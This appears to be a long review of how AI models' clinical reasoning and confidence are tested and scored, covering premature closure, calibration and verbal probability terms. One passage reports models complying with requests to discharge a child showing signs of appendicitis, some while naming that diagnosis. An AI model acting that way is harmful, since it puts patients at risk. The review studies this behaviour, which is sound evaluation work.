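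Defenders of the test can reply that it is meant for questions with no known answer. Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for "the patient looks worse than an hour ago", and one patient's outcome can't supply it. The experts' disagreement may also be reasonable, since the scale doesn't define how large a change must be to count as +1. An expert could know that the probability rose from 15% to 22% and still call that no real change.

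That reply is sound for judging how a patient looks, but much weaker for a D-dimer result. Where researchers have measured how often a finding occurs with and without the disease, a verifier should calculate the update and check the panel against it. Otherwise, a large enough panel is probably the best standard available. Even with 20 experts, the credits are unstable. If two of those who chose +1 had chosen 0 instead, the credit for answering 0 would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

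Another criticism is that people can raise their scores by avoiding extreme answers. Suppose a second question has the same split, but shifted one point up, with 12 experts choosing +2, 6 choosing +1 and 2 choosing 0. A student who knows that both findings favour the diagnosis, but not how strongly, would average 0.75 by answering +1 to both and 0.58 by answering +2 to both. Answering +1 does better because it has neighbours on both sides, so it earns partial credit more often. A model could likewise improve its score without learning any medicine by never using −2 or +2.

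Rewarding moderate answers is partly justified, because someone who doesn't know how strong a finding is should give a moderate answer. Jiang and colleagues also note that performance on McCoy's benchmark tracked clinical expertise. This suggests that the score measures more than a habit of caution, but it isn't conclusive, since doctors may also become more cautious with experience. Reporting direction and strength separately would help distinguish expertise from caution. So would the correction for chance in *ER-Reason*, under which always answering 0 gets no credit.

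Neither change would let the test grade written reasoning. Jiang and colleagues call it a "deliberately constrained proxy" because its scores don't measure how a model handles uncertainty in free text. To apply the test to the sentence "the raised D-dimer makes me worry about a clot", a verifier would first have to decide whether the author meant +1 or +2, and experts could disagree about that too.

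## Do AI models settle on answers too early?

Language models often commit to an answer when they should ask for more information or decline. How often they do so depends heavily on what researchers count as settling too early. In one 2026 study, the rate ranged from 5% for one model on urgent questions to 96% for another on vague, harmless-looking ones. In another study, an older model did better than physicians at suggesting diagnoses for patients who had just reached an emergency department, when the least information was available.

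### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026: GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in early 2026, and DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of 2025. They define premature closure in a model as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". This is broader than the medical definition, since it includes going along with unsafe instructions.

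The team took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and deleted the correct option from half of them, leaving four wrong ones. The models could choose an option or abstain, but the team did not tell them that some questions had no right answer. On the altered questions, the models chose a wrong option 55–81% of the time. For AfriMed-QA, a collection of questions from African medical schools, the range was 53–82%.

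Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis while there is still something to find out. Choosing the best remaining option is slightly different. Suppose a question describes a patient who clearly has an embolism, but the only options are pneumonia, heart failure, asthma and a broken rib. The model has nothing left to find out, so if it picks pneumonia, its mistake is to accept a diagnosis that the evidence contradicts. It may also be following the convention of exams, in which "pneumonia" can mean "the closest of these four". The models had to state their confidence from 0 to 1, but this isn't included in the error rate, so picking pneumonia with a confidence of 0.2 counts the same as picking it with 0.95.

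On the other hand, the instructions explicitly allowed the models to abstain. The models also did well on the unaltered questions, so they must often have known enough to notice that the right answer was missing from the altered ones. The test is good evidence that models tend to accept a question as posed, but weaker evidence that they stop investigating too soon.

### Vague questions, with and without warning signs

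Handler and colleagues also used 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. They counted different behaviour as premature closure for each type of question.

| Type of question | Number | Premature closure if the model | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, low risk | 181 | answers without seeking clarification | 81% |
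| Vague, possibly urgent | 180 | gives advice without directing the person to urgent care | 19% |
| Uncertain, so a hedge is needed | 250 | answers confidently without hedging or asking | about 30% (implied by the other figures) |
| Enough context to answer | 250 | (never counted) | 0% |

The overall average was 30%. It includes 250 questions on which a model could not fail, and without them it would be about 42%.

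For vague questions, the rate ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1 when the risk was low, but was only 5% to 36% when the question was urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but overlook missing context when a question looks harmless. They suggest that training data may contain more examples of urgency than of insufficient information.

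The scoring rules could produce much of this contrast by themselves. Suppose a model always lists possible causes and recommends suitable care. When someone writes that they have been short of breath since yesterday, the model replies that it could be an infection, asthma or a clot, and that they should go to an emergency department now. This reply passes even though the model asked no questions. When someone else writes that their hands sometimes shake, the model lists causes and suggests seeing a doctor. This reply fails because the model should have asked a question.

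Grok 3 gave almost exactly this reply to a patient with recurring hand tremors. It set out a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice, recommended follow-up, and scored 0.08 on the physicians' criteria. A list of possible causes leaves the diagnosis open, so a medical teacher might call the reply unhelpful but would be unlikely to call it premature closure. The instructions had also asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages questions. The 81% does show that these models seldom asked for missing details before answering.

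GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the open-ended replies, including their own. The published rates use GPT-5.4's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench. It may have favoured its own replies, although it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of itself on another set of questions. The two judges agreed fairly strongly on premature closure (0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but physicians might have disagreed with both.

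### Unsafe requests and a safety prompt

That other set contained 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers, and the average failure rate was 78%. In one query, a five-year-old has had sharp pain in the lower right abdomen for three days, with fever and several signs of appendicitis. The user tells the model to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but still complied, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The models that complied in this example recognised the danger, or could have, and followed the instruction anyway, rather than settling on a wrong diagnosis.

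Handler and colleagues then added a safety prompt, an instruction placed before each question. For the exams, they told models to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For open-ended questions, they told models to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when lacking information. The table gives each model's failure rate before and after they added the prompt.

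| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64% → 42% | 81% → 65% | 55% → 48% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% |
| AfriMed-QA | 68% → 47% | 82% → 66% | 53% → 45% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% |
| HealthBench | 21% → 16% | 25% → 19% | 34% → 28% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% |
| Unsafe requests | 74% → 54% | 59% → 51% | 77% → 62% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% |

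The prompt helped every model on every test, and its drawbacks were usually small. Four of the models lost an average of one percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered exam questions. Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions, lost more. On HealthBench questions with enough context, the models needlessly asked for clarification or referred the person elsewhere about 3.5% of the time with either prompt.

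The table also suggests that the tests do not measure a single tendency. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest failure rate on both exams and the lowest on unsafe requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exams and second worst on HealthBench. A hospital looking for the "least hasty" model would therefore choose a different one depending on the test it used.

More elaborate instructions may do better than a short prompt. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework meant to make models seek context and hedge. BODHI raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Changes this large suggest that a model's failure to ask is partly a default that instructions can override. BODHI's developers have so far tested it only on written cases.

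### How a differential diagnosis "fails"

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) examined the start of diagnosis more closely. They tested 21 models, released between early 2024 and December 2025, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, from a differential diagnosis through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group, reported in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

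Those two figures appear to come from different ways of scoring. The questions ask for every option that applies, and Rao and colleagues count an answer as a "failure" unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect ones. HealthDay (2026) reports that failure rates by this measure were above 80% for differentials and below 40% for final diagnoses. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on differentials at around 75% when partial credit is given. The release seems to have set a partial-credit success rate for the final diagnosis beside an all-or-nothing failure rate for the differential.

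A model that judges each condition correctly 75% of the time can still fail more than 80% of questions under strict scoring, which requires every condition to be right. If a question lists six conditions and the judgments are independent, the model gets all six right with probability 0.75⁶, or 18%, so it fails 82% of the time. Strict scoring therefore lowers scores most on the questions with the most to decide, and differentials usually have the most. Even with partial credit, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses.

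Rao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but their scores can't establish that, because a model that lists one disease too many fails in the same way as a model that lists only one disease. Cao and Chen, whose VeriDx system also tests models in stages, found that models often list too many possible diagnoses. Finding out which error is more common would require counting omissions and additions separately. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings switched off. No clinicians took the same test, so the study does not show whether doctors would find the first stage just as hard.

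The study's combined score, called PrIME-LLM, needs similar care. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas on five axes, join the points into a pentagon, and divide its area by the area for perfect accuracy. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the plot, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy in all five areas scores the square of that accuracy. The models' overall accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90, so they would have scored 0.66 to 0.81 even with no weak areas. They actually scored 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from multiplying accuracies together, and only a little from weak differentials.

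### Stopping without asking

Testing whether a model settles on an answer too early requires letting it keep gathering information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 models dating from December 2024 to February 2026. A specialist in blood diseases invented 20 difficult cases, mostly of blood cancer, so that no model could have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the model can request one piece of information at a time, such as a scan or a biopsy, until it chooses to give a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

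| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34% | 49% | 47% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17% | 7% | 12% |

The information available in the last round included the genetic results on which treatment often depends, but the models obtained only about a quarter of that information. Models that obtained more information also tended to be more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). That fits the idea that stopping early caused errors, but better models may simply be better at both. Models shouldn't be expected to obtain everything, since not every test is worth ordering. No specialists worked through the cases under the same rules, so how much an expert would have requested is unknown.

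One case involved a 35-year-old man with relapsed leukaemia and a pulmonary embolism. Trinity, a model that Arcee AI released in January 2026, diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia in the first round. By the third round, it had added a genetic mutation to the diagnosis but still had not mentioned the relapse or the embolism. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring on an early level of detail, because the model identified the right disease but did not refine the diagnosis fully. Most of the decline in fully correct diagnoses came from cases like this. The expected answer also became more specific in each round, so a model could lose marks by repeating a diagnosis that had been correct in the first round.

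Braitsch and colleagues then looked for errors in the written reasoning of the 17 models for which it was fully available. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, marked the errors. It found them in only 89 of 1,008 pieces of reasoning (8.8%). The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B, from September 2025. The most common errors were search satisficing (ending the search after one plausible explanation), premature closure and anchoring.

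This low rate seems to conflict with the conclusion that such errors are the models' dominant weakness, but it excludes incomplete investigation, which the team was already measuring through the requests. Claude judged each error on what the model knew at the time, which is the fair standard, but a model could still skip the decisive test without having an error marked. On a version of the IDEA scale for written reasoning, 91% of the pieces scored as high quality, while average accuracy in the cases was 56%. A verifier that reads only the steps a model wrote will have trouble noticing information the model never requested, so it also needs a list of what the model could have requested.

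### Where a model outperformed physicians

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They compared OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) with physicians in six experiments. In the most realistic one, o1 and two attending physicians read the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department at three points in their care, and each gave up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, judged whether each list contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

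| Lists containing the diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when the patient arrived and the least was known. This doesn't fit well with the view that models do badly at the uncertain start of a case. Scoring explains part of the difference from Rao and colleagues' results, because a list with the true diagnosis and four poor suggestions counts as a success in this study but would have failed in theirs.

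The task also could not reveal premature closure. Asking for up to five diagnoses encourages the model to keep alternatives open, and the model never gets to decide whether to order another test. If the breathless patient had a pulmonary embolism, the answer "pneumonia, heart failure, pulmonary embolism, asthma" would earn full marks whether the model thought the probability of an embolism was 2% or 90%. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the model was giving second opinions, not making decisions in real time or managing patients.

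The other experiments tested different parts of a physician's work:

- **Published puzzle cases.** o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of 143 cases and put it first in 52%.
- **Written reasoning.** It earned a perfect score on the IDEA scale in 78 of 80 attempts, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. It was not significantly better at naming the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.
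- **Treatment decisions.** Its median score was 89%, and that of physicians using conventional resources was 34%.
- **Older diagnostic cases.** It scored 97% to the physicians' 74%, but with only six cases the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Probabilities.** It estimated the chance of disease before and after a test in five cases that 553 practitioners had already answered, the same group whose overestimates appeared at the start. It did about as well as the older GPT-4, and the practitioners' estimates varied far more.

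The Substack author allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 55-point gap in treatment decisions does not cleanly show that the model is superior. The probability experiment comes closest to the standard for a sound step, since it checks how far a test result changes an estimate. But its five cases are too few to show whether a model is well calibrated.

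Brodeur and colleagues tested the models alone, but in a hospital a doctor may already have a theory. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, released between May 2024 and December 2025, on 61 published cases. Seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the true one made 14 of the 21 versions significantly less likely to include the true diagnosis in their own answers. The rate fell by 29.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, the oldest model, but hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points without extended reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure was one of the best remedies, so doctors who record their uncertainty can help prevent later readers, including AI models,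 from repeating their mistakes.

### The leading models in late 2026

None of these medical studies tested the leading models as of the end of 2026. The best recent figures on guessing are for factual questions and come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer a question correctly.

| Model | When tested | Guessing rate |
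|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The firm published the first figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. Judging by the spread, developers can now build leading models that usually decline to answer, rather than guess, when they don't have the answer.

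The guessing rate measures how often a model answers when it doesn't know, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the other 10, giving about 6 wrong answers. Another model knows 40 and guesses on 11% of the other 60, giving about 7. A person using the first model would see slightly fewer errors but have less warning of them.

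Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish a model's confidence in a claim from its judgment of its own competence, which should determine whether it answers, looks something up or asks for help. They treat errors in both as miscalibration and partly blame scoring that rewards guesses. The guessing rate measures whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but a diagnosis also requires it to recognise the limits of the evidence. A model that knows everything in the textbooks about embolism and never guesses could still diagnose one after a positive D-dimer, which isn't enough to confirm it.

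Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, is the newest model in the medical studies described so far, and it mostly made the opposite error. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, it failed to give any diagnosis far more often than it gave one too early. On a different test, its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, chose an option on four in five of the exam questions that had no right answer. The tests differ too much to show that the newer model is more cautious. But training a model only to avoid answering too soon could easily make it wait too long.

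## How can expressions of confidence be checked?

To check expressions of confidence, a researcher collects many claims, records how sure the author was of each, and counts how many proved true. If the author gave percentages, the researcher can compare them directly with the share of claims that proved true. If the author wrote "likely" or "possible", the researcher first has to decide what number the word stands for, and readers disagree about that.

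### Two scores for stated probabilities

The Brier score of a claim is the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and what happened, y, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The score for a set of claims is the average, and lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) set out the usual estimate. It sorts claims into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, and averages the gaps:

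ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average stated probability|

Suppose a doctor makes ten diagnoses, gives each a probability of 80%, and is right about six. All ten fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20. Each correct diagnosis has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Giving each diagnosis 60% would have lowered the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. Even giving each one 50% would have produced a better Brier score, 0.25.

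Ten claims are too few to prove overconfidence. If a doctor's claims made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time, independently of one another, there is still about a 12% chance that six or fewer out of ten will come true. The chance that 60 or fewer out of 100 will come true is less than 1 in 100,000.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a doctor estimates a 10% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, 20 of whom have it, and a 20% chance for each of another 100, 10 of whom have it. In a single bin from 0 to 25%, the average estimate and the share with the disease are both 15%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10.

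### Calibrated but uninformative

A doctor can be perfectly calibrated without learning anything about the patient. In the worked example, 15% of patients with a suspected embolism have one, so a doctor who says "15%" every time has an ECE of 0. The table compares this doctor with two who use tests, again assuming that the scan's errors are unrelated to the blood test's.

| How the doctor estimates | Estimates | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
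|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 15% for everybody | 0 | 0.50 | 0.128 |
| Uses the D-dimer result | 22% or 2% | 0 | 0.68 | 0.119 |
| Also scans everyone with a positive D-dimer | 85%, 5% or 2% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.048 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which here means how well the estimates separate patients with an embolism from those without one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an embolism received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without one, counting ties as half. Giving every patient the base rate as their estimate yields an AUROC of 0.50, the same as chance.

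AUROC, by contrast, measures discrimination but not calibration, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. If the doctor who uses the scan halved every estimate, the AUROC would still be 0.90, although the estimates would be far too low. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score, but the score doesn't show which one caused a bad result, so a fair test reports the two separately.

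### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951, an American intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds this meant. Kent, who sat on the board that reviewed the report, had meant about 65%. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

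Kent proposed a table of phrases with fixed probability ranges. "Probable" or "likely" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. "Probably not" or "unlikely" would mean 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take 5. An embolism at 22% is then "unlikely", but the patient's original 15% falls in the gap between "almost certainly not" and "unlikely". Some of Kent's colleagues thought the table gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to print it in every report.

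People agree more closely on the meaning of some expressions of confidence than others. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of analysts and policy staff. The analysts' most common value for "likely" was 70%, and 83% of them answered within 10 percentage points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49% of them were within 10 points of the most common answer.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, whose participants included physicians, students and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. The main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from 0 or 100%, so if "likely" means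 72%, "very likely" should mean about 86%.

That prediction fits a later review of how the public understands medical language. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that people took "likely" to mean 72% on average and "very likely" to mean 84%. "Probable" averaged 70%, and the averages in individual studies ranged only from 66% to 74%. But individual readings ranged from 20% to 100%, so a stable average across groups may be a poor guide to what one patient understands.

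The review's averages also show that calling an event unlikely suggests a different probability from calling its absence likely. "Unlikely" averaged 18%, so "an embolism is unlikely" suggests an 18% chance of embolism. "Likely" averaged 72%, so "it is likely that there is no embolism" suggests a 28% chance. The correct figure, 22%, lies between the two.

What people mean by "likely" also depends on context. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would slide. Perhaps even a 10% risk seems high to someone deciding whether to cross a slope. Similarly, a doctor might call a 22% chance of an embolism "likely" because that is high for such a dangerous condition.

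Readers understand a phrase such as "very unlikely" better when its numerical range appears beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the vocabulary of a US intelligence standard, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Readers' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time without guidance and 66% of the time when the range followed the phrase in brackets. Patients seem to welcome numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

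### Turning words into scores

The simplest way to score an expression of confidence is to assign it one probability. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* presents a scale on which "consistent with" means over 90%, "suggestive of" about 75%, "possible" about 50% and "less likely" under 25%. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, a study of physicians diagnosing patients on video, uses an earlier scale with "probable" at 68% and "possible" at 51%.

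The result of a check can depend on the scale used to convert words into probabilities. Suppose a doctor calls ten diagnoses "possible" and four prove correct. On the LELEX scale, where "possible" means 50%, the doctor is overconfident by 10 points. With the 43% that Andreadis and colleagues found for lay readers, the gap is 3 points.

Assigning a single number to a phrase also discards disagreement among readers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools human readings into a lookup table for judging language models. In one of its sources, the middle half of readers placed "likely" between 55% and 85%, and the table lists the midpoint, 70%. A model that wrote "likely" for claims with a 57% chance of being true would look overconfident, even though many readers read the word that way.

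Wang and colleagues instead represent each phrase as a distribution of probabilities, fitted to a survey of how radiologists understand it. Each claim counts partly towards several bins. Suppose half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 80%. A radiologist uses it for ten findings, and seven prove correct. On a fixed scale that puts "likely" at 70%, the ECE is 0. Under the distribution method, half the weight goes to a bin at 60% and half to a bin at 80%. Each bin is 10 points from the true rate, so the ECE is 0.10. The extra error comes from the word's vagueness, which can mislead a reader even when the writer is right on average.

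Wang and colleagues also calculate how an author should reword claims to improve calibration, such as by changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". Their method can choose those uses at random, which could correct the author's overall calibration but would not identify which "likely" findings had weak evidence.

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) maps a ranking of hedging phrases onto a probability scale. Two radiologists set the scale by assigning probabilities to "less likely" and "most likely" in ten example sentences each. Ranking phrases is probably easier than assigning a probability to each, but the final numbers depend heavily on those two radiologists' judgments.

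Clearer wording can make a report more useful without new evidence. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, reviewers reclassified scan reports by matching their wording to set levels of certainty, without looking at the images again. The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. Appendicitis was more common at each higher level of certainty, so the radiologists' words carried information about the diagnosis.

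### How well physicians are calibrated

Physicians' confidence can stay high even when their accuracy falls sharply. In an online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If those ratings are read as 72% and 64%, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests, so overconfidence may contribute to settling on a diagnosis too early. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because nearly everyone misdiagnosed the harder cases.

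Confidence is also a poor guide to which doctor is more accurate. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence among internal medicine residents accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their average accuracy.

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* compared 553 practitioners' estimates with ranges calculated from published evidence, not with what happened to patients. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) later gave the same five cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, running each 100 times. The table shows the median estimates after a positive test.

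| Case | Evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Restricted blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Invented disease and test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

In the last case, the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects everyone who has it but is also positive for 5% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and only one of them is ill. The Istanbul doctors in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* gave the same wrong answer of 95% to a similar question.

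The survey responses can be used to distinguish a bad starting estimate from a bad update. Dividing a practitioner's odds after the test by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio they effectively used. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports. The practitioners still overestimated the final probability because they started at 20%, when the evidence supported at most 1%. For the exercise test, the update was far too large, with a median ratio of 21 when the evidence supported 2.0 to 2.7. After a negative mammogram, the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical practitioner did not lower their estimate.

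GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' before testing and after negative results, but it made some of the same large mistakes after positive results. Rodman and colleagues suggest that part of its advantage came from having less varied answers. One model answering repeatedly naturally varies less than 553 people do. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the later o1-preview did only about as well when Brodeur and colleagues gave it the same cases.

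### What a model's words should match

A language model's hedge can be accurate in one sense and misleading in another, because researchers compare hedges with three different things.

| Compared with | What researchers measure | A mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | How consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again | It writes "likely" whether 95% or 50% of its repeated answers agree. |
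| Accuracy | How often its "likely" claims are true | Only half of its "likely" claims are true. |
| The reader's understanding | What probability a reader takes from "likely" | It uses "likely" for 50%, and the reader assumes 72%. |

Suppose a model diagnoses an embolism every time it processes a particular patient's record, and writes "almost certainly an embolism". The wording matches the model's internal confidence, and a doctor would understand it correctly, but it still misleads the doctor if the patient has pneumonia.

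Models have tended to overstate their accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite a test of short factual questions on which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Training can narrow the gap. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a version of the Brier score to train three small models to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on the kind of question used in training, but only from 0.38 to 0.20 on questions that commonly mislead people. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 0.63 to 0.42 on the kind of question used in training.

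Models interpret probability words similarly to people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions conveys. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

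Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number that word meant. The leading models usually gave a number close to the original, but a few others did no better than chance. These tests used words without any surrounding claim. According to earlier research that Petridis and colleagues cite, models read the same hedge as a higher probability when they believe the statement attached to it. A model acting as a verifier could therefore read the author's hedge differently depending on whether it believes the diagnosis.

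Petridis and colleagues also cite a study in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and longer explanations increased their confidence without making the answers more accurate. Even with a well-chosen hedge, readers may therefore trust an answer too much if a long, fluent explanation follows.

### Do hedges reflect a model's internal confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. They then asked each question several more times, and another language model judged which new answers contradicted the original sentence. If 2 of 10 did, they put the model's internal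 confidence in that sentence at 0.8.

For each hedge, Liu and Cohan averaged the internal confidence of the sentences containing it. If a model's "I think" sentences averaged 0.8, then "I think" meant 80% confidence for that model, whatever people understand by it. Liu and Cohan checked whether this value held for new questions.

For questions from the same set, a hedge's value was fairly accurate, differing from the model's actual confidence by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the value to a different set, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. This seems to be partly because the confidence behind a hedge tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate. "I think" could therefore accompany fairly sure answers to easy questions and much less sure answers to hard ones.

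The models also used different hedges for similar levels of confidence. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the hedges' values was between 8% and 29% of their average. If the values averaged 0.8, a standard deviation of 20% of the average would be 16 points, which isn't negligible, and the larger models did show several distinct levels. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at 8%, which would be only about 6 points. Those two models also had among the smallest errors across sets, but a model whose hedges all mean nearly the same thing will look stable without communicating much.

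Most models appeared to rank their hedges consistently from one set to another, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they removed it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models they reported, whether the model hedged at all was therefore a clearer signal than which hedge it chose. Telling four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made their hedges less distinct.

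These results come from question-answering tasks, and Liu and Cohan note that hedges may work differently in long reasoning. Agreement between repeated answers is also an indirect measure of confidence. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it consistently and count as confident.

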